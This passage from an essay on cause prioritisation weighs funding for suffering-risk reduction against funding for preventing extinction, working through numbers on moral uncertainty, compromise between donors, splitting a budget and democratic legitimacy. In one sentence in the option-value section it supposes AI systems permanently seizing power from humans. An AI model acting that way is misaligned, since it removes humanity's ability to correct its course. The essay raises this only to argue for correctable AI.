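Many projects affect both risks. The value of such a project is the sum of its two effects, *waS* + *b*(*vH* − *wT*), where *a* and *b* now measure what the same project does to each risk. It can be the best project overall without being the best at reducing either risk, even if Althaus is right that one project is unlikely to be the most cost-effective way to achieve both aims. Suppose an AI governance project reduces s-risks by 60% as much as a specialist s-risk project does, and extinction risk by 60% as much as a specialist extinction project does. In the second case, it is better than both specialist projects for anyone with a weight between about 6 and 13.

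In the formula, the s-risk adds suffering to an otherwise happy future. If the s-risk would instead replace that future, preventing the s-risk also saves the happiness, which adds *avH* to the value of s-risk work. The break-even weight in the second case then falls from 9.1 to 8.2. In the first case, s-risk work becomes better at any weight, even zero.

Another option is to make good futures much better. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* notes that this could be worth more than preventing extinction if very bad futures are very unlikely and good ones vary enormously in value. If the best future contains 10,000 units of happiness, moving a one-in-a-million chance from a future with 100 units to the best one gains 0.0099 units in expectation. For a classical utilitarian, that is about 100 times what preventing extinction gains in the example. A weight below the break-even weight is therefore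 a reason to prefer preventing extinction to s-risk work, but not a reason to prefer it to every other option.

Lexical views don't fit the formula because they put no finite weight on the worst suffering. Baumann observes that for views which accept no trade-off involving severe suffering, whether to focus on suffering is purely a question of values. Facts still matter when someone with such a view chooses between two projects that both aim to reduce suffering, or when a project might backfire. For anyone who puts a very high finite weight on the worst suffering, the formula gives preventing extinction a negative value. But the formula counts only happiness and suffering, so it leaves out rights, cooperation and other reasons not to welcome extinction.

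### Common errors

People who combine these judgements can count neglectedness twice. Suppose experts estimate directly that $1 million would lower the chance of the s-risk by 1 in 10 million. If the funder multiplies that reduction by 100 because preventing extinction receives 100 times as much money, the break-even weight drops from 9.1 to 0.1. Checking the units exposes the error, because an estimate that is already per million dollars needs no further adjustment for budgets.

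The break-even weight will be too low if we ignore indirect work and too high if we count it twice. Suppose other fields do $90 million of work that is as useful against s-risks as the $10 million spent directly. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct spending and lowers its estimate of solvability to allow for indirect work. We could instead count the full $100 million and leave the solvability estimate unchanged. Either method gives a break-even weight of 50 in the second case. Making neither adjustment gives 9.1, and making both gives 90.

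Another error is to change the definition of an s-risk between steps. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a mostly happy future with 1 unit of severe suffering, and a 0.01% chance of a hellish one with 100 units. Together they contribute 0.02 units of expected suffering, and the break-even weight is 4.8. Someone who multiplies the 1% probability by the 100 units gets 1 unit of expected suffering and a break-even weight of 0.1. Writing the definition next to each probability, size and budget makes the mismatch visible.

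Defining a problem more broadly can also make it look more promising. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* describes how someone could add neglected and nearly unsolvable problems to a cause until it is 1,000 times as important. If they then assume that tractability falls by a factor of 100 at most, the cause appears at least ten times better, even though the next donation would pay for the same project.

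Comparing total stakes instead of the effects of extra work can reverse the answer. In the first case, eliminating extinction risk would be worth 9.8 units to a classical utilitarian, and eliminating the s-risk would be worth 1. But the next $1 million would do about ten times as much good if spent on s-risks as on extinction risk. If the conclusion stays the same whatever one assumes about budgets and tractability, that is a sign of this error. Baumann describes a related bias called proportion dominance, which makes cutting suffering from 10 units to 0 seem better than cutting it from 100 to 90.

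Finally, the formula applies only to the next $1 million, so it would be a mistake to treat priority as all or nothing. A large group needs to know when to stop funding s-risk work. If spending on extinction stays at $1 billion and returns are logarithmic, a classical utilitarian in the first case should favour s-risk work until spending on it reaches about $102 million. In the second case, someone with a weight of 20, more than twice the break-even weight, should favour it only until spending reaches about $25 million. Beyond these thresholds, each should give the next $1 million to preventing extinction.

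## Deciding when unsure of one's values or in disagreement with others

Both funders know exactly how much weight they give suffering, but most people don't. Someone may find classical utilitarianism the most convincing view and still see a fair chance that suffering matters far more than happiness. Philosophers call this kind of doubt moral uncertainty, and better forecasts can't remove it.

Suppose a funder is 80% confident that the right weight on suffering is 1 and 20% confident that it is 50. The s-risk has a 0.01% chance of occurring, as in the worked example with a break-even weight of 9.1. In that example, spending $1 million on s-risk work prevents 10 millionths of a unit of suffering. Spending the same money on preventing extinction adds 100 millionths of a unit of happiness and about 1 millionth of a unit of suffering. The funder could also support the AI governance project that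 reduces each risk by 60% as much as a specialist project does.

| Value of $1 million, in millionths of a unit of happiness | If the weight is 1 | If the weight is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| S-risk work | 10 | 500 |
| Preventing extinction | 99 | 49.5 |
| AI governance project | 65 | 330 |

### Following the likeliest view

The simplest rule is to act on whichever view seems most likely to be correct. The funder would then use a weight of 1 and work on preventing extinction.

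MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject this rule in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) because its advice depends on how finely people divide up the views. Suppose the funder learns that classical utilitarianism comes in five equally plausible versions that differ only in rare cases irrelevant to this decision. Each version now has a probability of 16%, so the view with a weight of 50 becomes the most likely single view. Under the rule, the funder should then switch to s-risk work, even though nothing relevant to the choice has changed.

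Choosing the option that is most likely to be right avoids this problem, since preventing extinction still has an 80% chance of being right. But this rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. In one of the book's cases, a woman is unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each either fine or extremely wrong, depending on whether it does, and a third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems the sensible choice, but the rule would never select it, because she is certain that it isn't the best one.

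### Averaging across views

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to calculate expected value across moral views, weighting an option's value under each view by the probability that the view is correct. They see no good reason to treat moral uncertainty differently from uncertainty about facts.

For the funder, s-risk work is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 500 = 108, and preventing extinction is worth 89. The governance project is worth the most, at 118, although it isn't the best option on either view. If it weren't available, the funder should choose s-risk work, despite being 80% confident that preventing extinction is better.

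### Putting two views on one scale

These sums assume that a unit of happiness is worth the same on both views. But one could equally assume that a unit of suffering is equally bad on both. A person with a weight of 50 then doesn't think suffering is 50 times as bad as a classical utilitarian thinks. They think happiness is worth a fiftieth as much. All the values in the last column have to be divided by 50, and the comparison between s-risk work and preventing extinction changes:

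| | A unit of happiness counts the same | A unit of suffering counts the same |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of s-risk work if the weight is 1 | 10 − 99 = −89 | 10 − 99 = −89 |
| Advantage if the weight is 50 | 500 − 49.5 = +450.5 | 10 − 1 = +9 |
| Average, with probabilities of 80% and 20% | +19 | −69 |
| Probability of a weight of 50 needed to favour s-risk work | 16.5% | 91% |

Whether s-risk work or preventing extinction ranks higher depends on which of the two scales we use. Someone who is sure the weight is 50 makes the same choices on either scale, so we can't tell from their choices which scale is correct.

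The same difficulty arises with animals. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who thinks human welfare is probably 10,000 times as important as animal welfare, but that the two might be equally important. On the book's illustrative numbers, a probability of about 1% that they are equal is enough to make eating chicken a mistake if equality means animals matter 10,000 times more than this person supposed, but it takes about 99% if equality means humans matter 10,000 times less. MacAskill (2019) concludes in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* that moral uncertainty can't settle practical questions by itself, because several ways of comparing views are reasonable.

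Philosophers have proposed three kinds of remedy. One is to find something the views agree on and use it as the common unit. This works fairly well for someone torn between counting everyone and counting only people alive today, since both views value a present person's happiness. It doesn't help the funder, who could use either happiness or suffering as the common unit.

Another remedy is to give each view equal influence, for instance by rescaling its values so that its best and worst options are one unit apart. If the funder's options are s-risk work, preventing extinction and doing nothing, the gap between the first two is about 0.9 on both views, and preventing extinction wins because the view favouring it is more probable. But the result can depend on options nobody would choose. Suppose a reckless project would destroy 1,000 millionths of a unit of happiness and prevent 20 of suffering.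 With a weight of 1 on suffering, it is far worse than doing nothing, and with a weight of 50 it is exactly as good. Including it widens the range of values at a weight of 1, so the rescaled gap between s-risk work and preventing extinction shrinks to 0.08 on that view, and s-risk work wins. Rescaling over all possible options avoids this, but these are hard to define. Equalising the variance of the values instead of the range raises the same question about which options to include.

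MacAskill and colleagues defend a third approach, in which moral views share a scale from the start. Two people can then agree on every ranking and ratio but still hold different views, because one thinks everything matters more. Which scale fits someone who finds a weight of 50 plausible depends on their reason. If accounts of torture persuaded them that agony is far worse than they had thought, the scale with a fixed unit of happiness fits better. The other scale fits better if they now value happiness less because they came to suspect that an untroubled state lacks nothing.

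The funder can also divide their confidence between the scales. If they give each version of the 50-to-1 view a probability of 10%, preventing extinction comes out ahead by 25 millionths. S-risk work comes out ahead only if the version with higher stakes gets at least 79% of the confidence the funder has in a weight of 50. This makes the judgement explicit but gives the funder no method for making it.

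MacAskill and colleagues argue that an uncertain person should lean towards relieving suffering, because some reasonable views give it more importance than promoting happiness and none gives it less. This conclusion holds on either scale. In the example, averaging the views has the same effect as being certain of a weight of 10.8 on the first scale and about 1.2 on the second. Both weights are above 1, but only 10.8 is above the break-even weight.

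The scale also affects how much money is worth spending on moral reflection. If the funder is choosing only between s-risk work and preventing extinction, learning the correct weight would be worth up to 40% of the budget when happiness is the common unit, but only 2% when suffering is. In practice, reflection is worth less because philosophers rarely settle such questions.

### An imagined parliament

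The funder can avoid the common scale by imagining a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its probability, here 80 for the view with a weight of 1 and 20 for the view with a weight of 50. The delegates bargain over what to do, and each judges a proposed deal only by their own values.

If the parliament holds a single vote, the 80 delegates win and the money goes to preventing extinction. Bargaining matters when there are several decisions or a budget to divide. The 20 delegates might give way on questions they care less about, such as which extinction risk to tackle, in return for some s-risk work.

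The outcome depends on what happens if the talks fail. The minority has little to offer if the majority can then spend the whole budget, but it is in a much stronger position if each group can spend its own share. Using the parliament therefore means choosing a fallback instead of a scale. I think this is some progress, because we can judge a fallback by whether it is fair, whereas it isn't clear what would make a scale correct.

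### When large populations decide the answer

Averaging across moral views gives the most influence to the views with the most at stake. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) shows what this means for preventing extinction, using the example of someone who gives some probability to the total view and some to a view on which only people who already exist count.

Suppose humanity would last another million years, with 7 billion people per century, each living for 100 years. The present generation can lower the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being. That sacrifice is equivalent to 7 million lives. On the total view, it saves an expected 700 million lives, so the net gain is 99 times the loss on a view that counts only existing people. If the two views agree about the value of a present person's well-being,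 the total view prevails if it is at least about 1% as likely as its rival. A ratio of one in 100 million is enough in the case of settling space, on what Greaves and Ord consider fairly conservative assumptions.

They prove that, as the affected population grows, any confidence in the total view, however small, is eventually enough for it to outweigh many rivals, including the view that only average well-being matters. A more exact version of the result covers critical-level views, on which adding a person is good only if their well-being exceeds some positive level. Someone with 40% confidence in the total view and 10% in a view with a critical level of 50 should act as if the level were 10. If most future lives would fall below 10, a large future population is a reason against survival.

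Greaves and Ord also acknowledge that they leave out views on which some outcomes can't be compared, and that the total view may not prevail in practice if one rescales views to give them equal influence. They accept that a reader might take their result as a reason to reject averaging, since a tiny probability that something horrible is extremely good shouldn't dictate anyone's choices. But they compare ordinary decisions about extinction to buying house insurance. They think an honest enquirer should probably give the total view and its critical-level relatives at least 1% credence.

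Tarsney and Thomas reach a related conclusion without relying on moral uncertainty. They argue in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) that if there are enough beings our choices can't affect, someone who cares about average well-being will rank outcomes much as a critical-level view does. Suppose a billion unaffected beings have an average well-being of 10. Adding 1,000 people at 15 raises the average very slightly, and adding 2,000 raises it by almost exactly twice as much, so the number of people added matters even to someone who cares only about the average.

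This favours preventing extinction over reducing s-risks less strongly than it may seem to. *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* (Rozendal, 2019) makes the point about all theories that set no limit on how much value is possible, and most suffering-focused views set no limit on how bad suffering can get. If every future in the worked example were 1,000 times larger, every number in the funder's first table would be too, and the best option would stay the same. Large populations make both the total view and suffering-focused views outweigh views that ignore the far future, but they aren't a reason to favour the total view over a suffering-focused one.

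Lexical views are harder to include when averaging across moral views. If no amount of happiness can make up for torture, preventing torture has infinite value compared with creating happiness, so even a 0.1% probability that this is right would make preventing torture the priority. But the same probability for a view that gives humanity's survival infinite value would be an equally strong reason to prioritize survival instead. Anyone who averages across views therefore needs to limit how much very unlikely views count, just as they do for very unlikely events.

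### Robustness against option value

People disagree about what makes a future good, but almost all agree that severe suffering is bad. DiGiovanni suggests that this agreement could make reducing s-risks the best choice for someone unsure of their values, even if it isn't the top priority under the view they find most plausible.

The agreement is only that s-risk work is good. In the funder's case, preventing extinction is also good at both weights, and at a weight of 1 it is ten times as good as s-risk work. It becomes harmful only at weights above 99. The robustness argument is therefore strongest for people who take very high weights or the strict Asymmetry seriously, because they must consider that preventing extinction might do harm. The argument also depends on how s-risks are reduced, since few people would want to spare the miserable 1% of a population in a way that also prevented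 the happy 99% from existing.

The main competing argument is based on option value. In the version that DiGiovanni attributes to MacAskill, even people who currently lean towards s-risk work should try to prevent extinction, because they are unsure of their values and later generations might discover a better goal.

However, some s-risks also remove the chance to decide later. According to DiGiovanni, this could happen if AI systems permanently took power from humans, or if people started settling space before they had finished reflecting, because the distances between settlements would then make it very hard to agree. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity reflects carefully before anything becomes permanent. If it does, the chance of the s-risk is 1 in a million, and if it doesn't, 1 in 5,000. The total risk is still about 0.01%, but more than 99% of it comes from futures where nobody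 can decide later, which is the option that survival was meant to preserve.

Keeping options open is a good reason to prevent extinction, and an equally good reason to prevent any other irreversible loss of control. It supports building AI systems that people can correct and delaying irreversible commitments more than it supports survival by whatever means. DiGiovanni notes that option value needn't favour working to prevent extinction from AI if s-risks are easier to avert or if someone is better suited to work on them.

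### Gains from compromise

People who are certain of their own values still have to live with others who disagree. Suppose Ruth, with a weight of 1, has $800,000 to give, and Omar, with a weight of 50, has $200,000. Each could fund their own favourite, or they could each move $200,000 to the AI governance project and leave Ruth's other $600,000 with extinction prevention. If returns stay constant over these sums, the results in millionths are:

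| | Value to Ruth | Value to Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Each funds their own favourite | 81 | 140 |
| They keep the deal | 86 | 162 |
| Ruth breaks the deal | 92 | 106 |
| Omar breaks the deal | 75 | 196 |

Both do better with the deal, and nobody has to compare Ruth's units with Omar's. But each would do even better by breaking it while the other kept it, so they need some trust or a way to check on each other. Donors can publish their grants or pay into a joint fund. Deals also give people a reason to exaggerate how far apart their values are, which is easier to get away with among strangers than among people who expect to work together for years.

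Someone who puts a very high weight on suffering might consider obstructing work to prevent extinction, or even making extinction more likely, because at a weight of 200, $1 million spent on such work does 102 millionths of harm. Suffering-focused writers reject this as uncooperative and likely to backfire. A further reason to reject it is that, at the same weight, $1 million of s-risk work does 2,000 millionths of good, about 20 times what they would gain by cancelling out the $1 million spent on preventing extinction, and hardly anyone would object to it.

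People who mainly want humanity to survive could also show restraint by avoiding projects that raise s-risks for little gain, or they could fund some s-risk work to make up for the risky projects they consider essential. Both sides also have reason to support preventing reckless races to build AI, improving international cooperation, and looking for AI safety methods that wouldn't cause terrible outcomes if they failed. Projects that both sides can support are harder to find than they may seem, because a project can appeal to everyone in general terms and still have side effects that matter enormously on one view.

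### Dividing a budget

A funder with $10 million might split it according to how likely they think each priority is to be right, with $2 million for s-risks and $8 million for extinction. This is easy to explain and doesn't require a common scale for comparing the two. But it would give s-risks $2 million even if no competent people were available to spend it.

Averaging across views can also lead to a divided budget, because returns diminish. In the example, s-risk work starts at 108 millionths per $1 million and preventing extinction at 89. With logarithmic returns, s-risk work is no longer the better option once total spending on it has risen from $10 million to about $12 million. A funder who treats happiness as the common unit should therefore give about $2 million to s-risk work and the rest to preventing extinction. This split matches the division by probability only by coincidence.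 If suffering is the common unit, all $10 million should go to preventing extinction.

These splits apply to the next $10 million, not to total spending worldwide. After the funder's grants, s-risk work would still receive only about 1% of the combined total, even though the funder thinks there is a 20% chance that suffering deserves 50 times the weight. A small donor likewise doesn't need to match the proportions they would like to see overall. If others already fund one cause more heavily than the donor thinks is right, the donor can give their whole donation to the other.

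A foundation that is considering the governance project could fund it first and divide the rest of its budget among the other options. This is reasonable if the project helps with both risks, because it limits the loss from choosing the wrong scale. The project is the best of the three options if happiness is the common unit. If suffering is the common unit, the project achieves about two thirds as much as preventing extinction, and s-risk work achieves only an eighth as much.

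### Who should decide

So far, the decision has been left to a donor or a movement. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object to letting a small group's values shape work that could affect all of humanity. They criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk, which combines total utilitarianism, longtermism and the hope that technology will let people become something better than human. They point out that under Nick Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth without major technological progress is an existential catastrophe, as is extinction in a nuclear war, and they doubt that many people would agree.

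Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. They acknowledge that unpopularity doesn't make a view false, but argue that relying on one unrepresentative view is risky when nobody knows which view is right. They want researchers to study extinction separately from the ethics of extinction, to use a wider range of approaches, and to find out what the public thinks through deliberative democratic processes as well as surveys. Experts would need strong arguments to dismiss the public's moral intuitions.

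The criticism also applies to the small field of s-risk work, since many of its writers hold suffering-focused views that most people don't share. Reducing s-risks is easier to defend in public than filling the galaxy with happy minds, but proposals to restrict space settlement or ban some kinds of digital minds would limit what everyone else may do.

Deliberation about s-risks excludes their most likely victims, which is less of a problem for most public questions. Digital minds, animals and people who don't exist yet can't vote or sit in a citizens' assembly. Majorities have tolerated factory farming for decades. An assembly could include members to speak for absent groups, but other people would still have to choose those members and decide which beings they represent.

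How much democratic approval a decision needs should depend on whom it binds. A donor who funds research on bargaining between AI systems spends their own money on a question others can ignore. Deciding the values of a powerful AI, or the rules for settling other planets, would bind everyone, possibly permanently. A foundation can reasonably act on its own best guess about how much weight to give suffering when it funds research others can ignore, but not when it makes decisions that would bind everyone.
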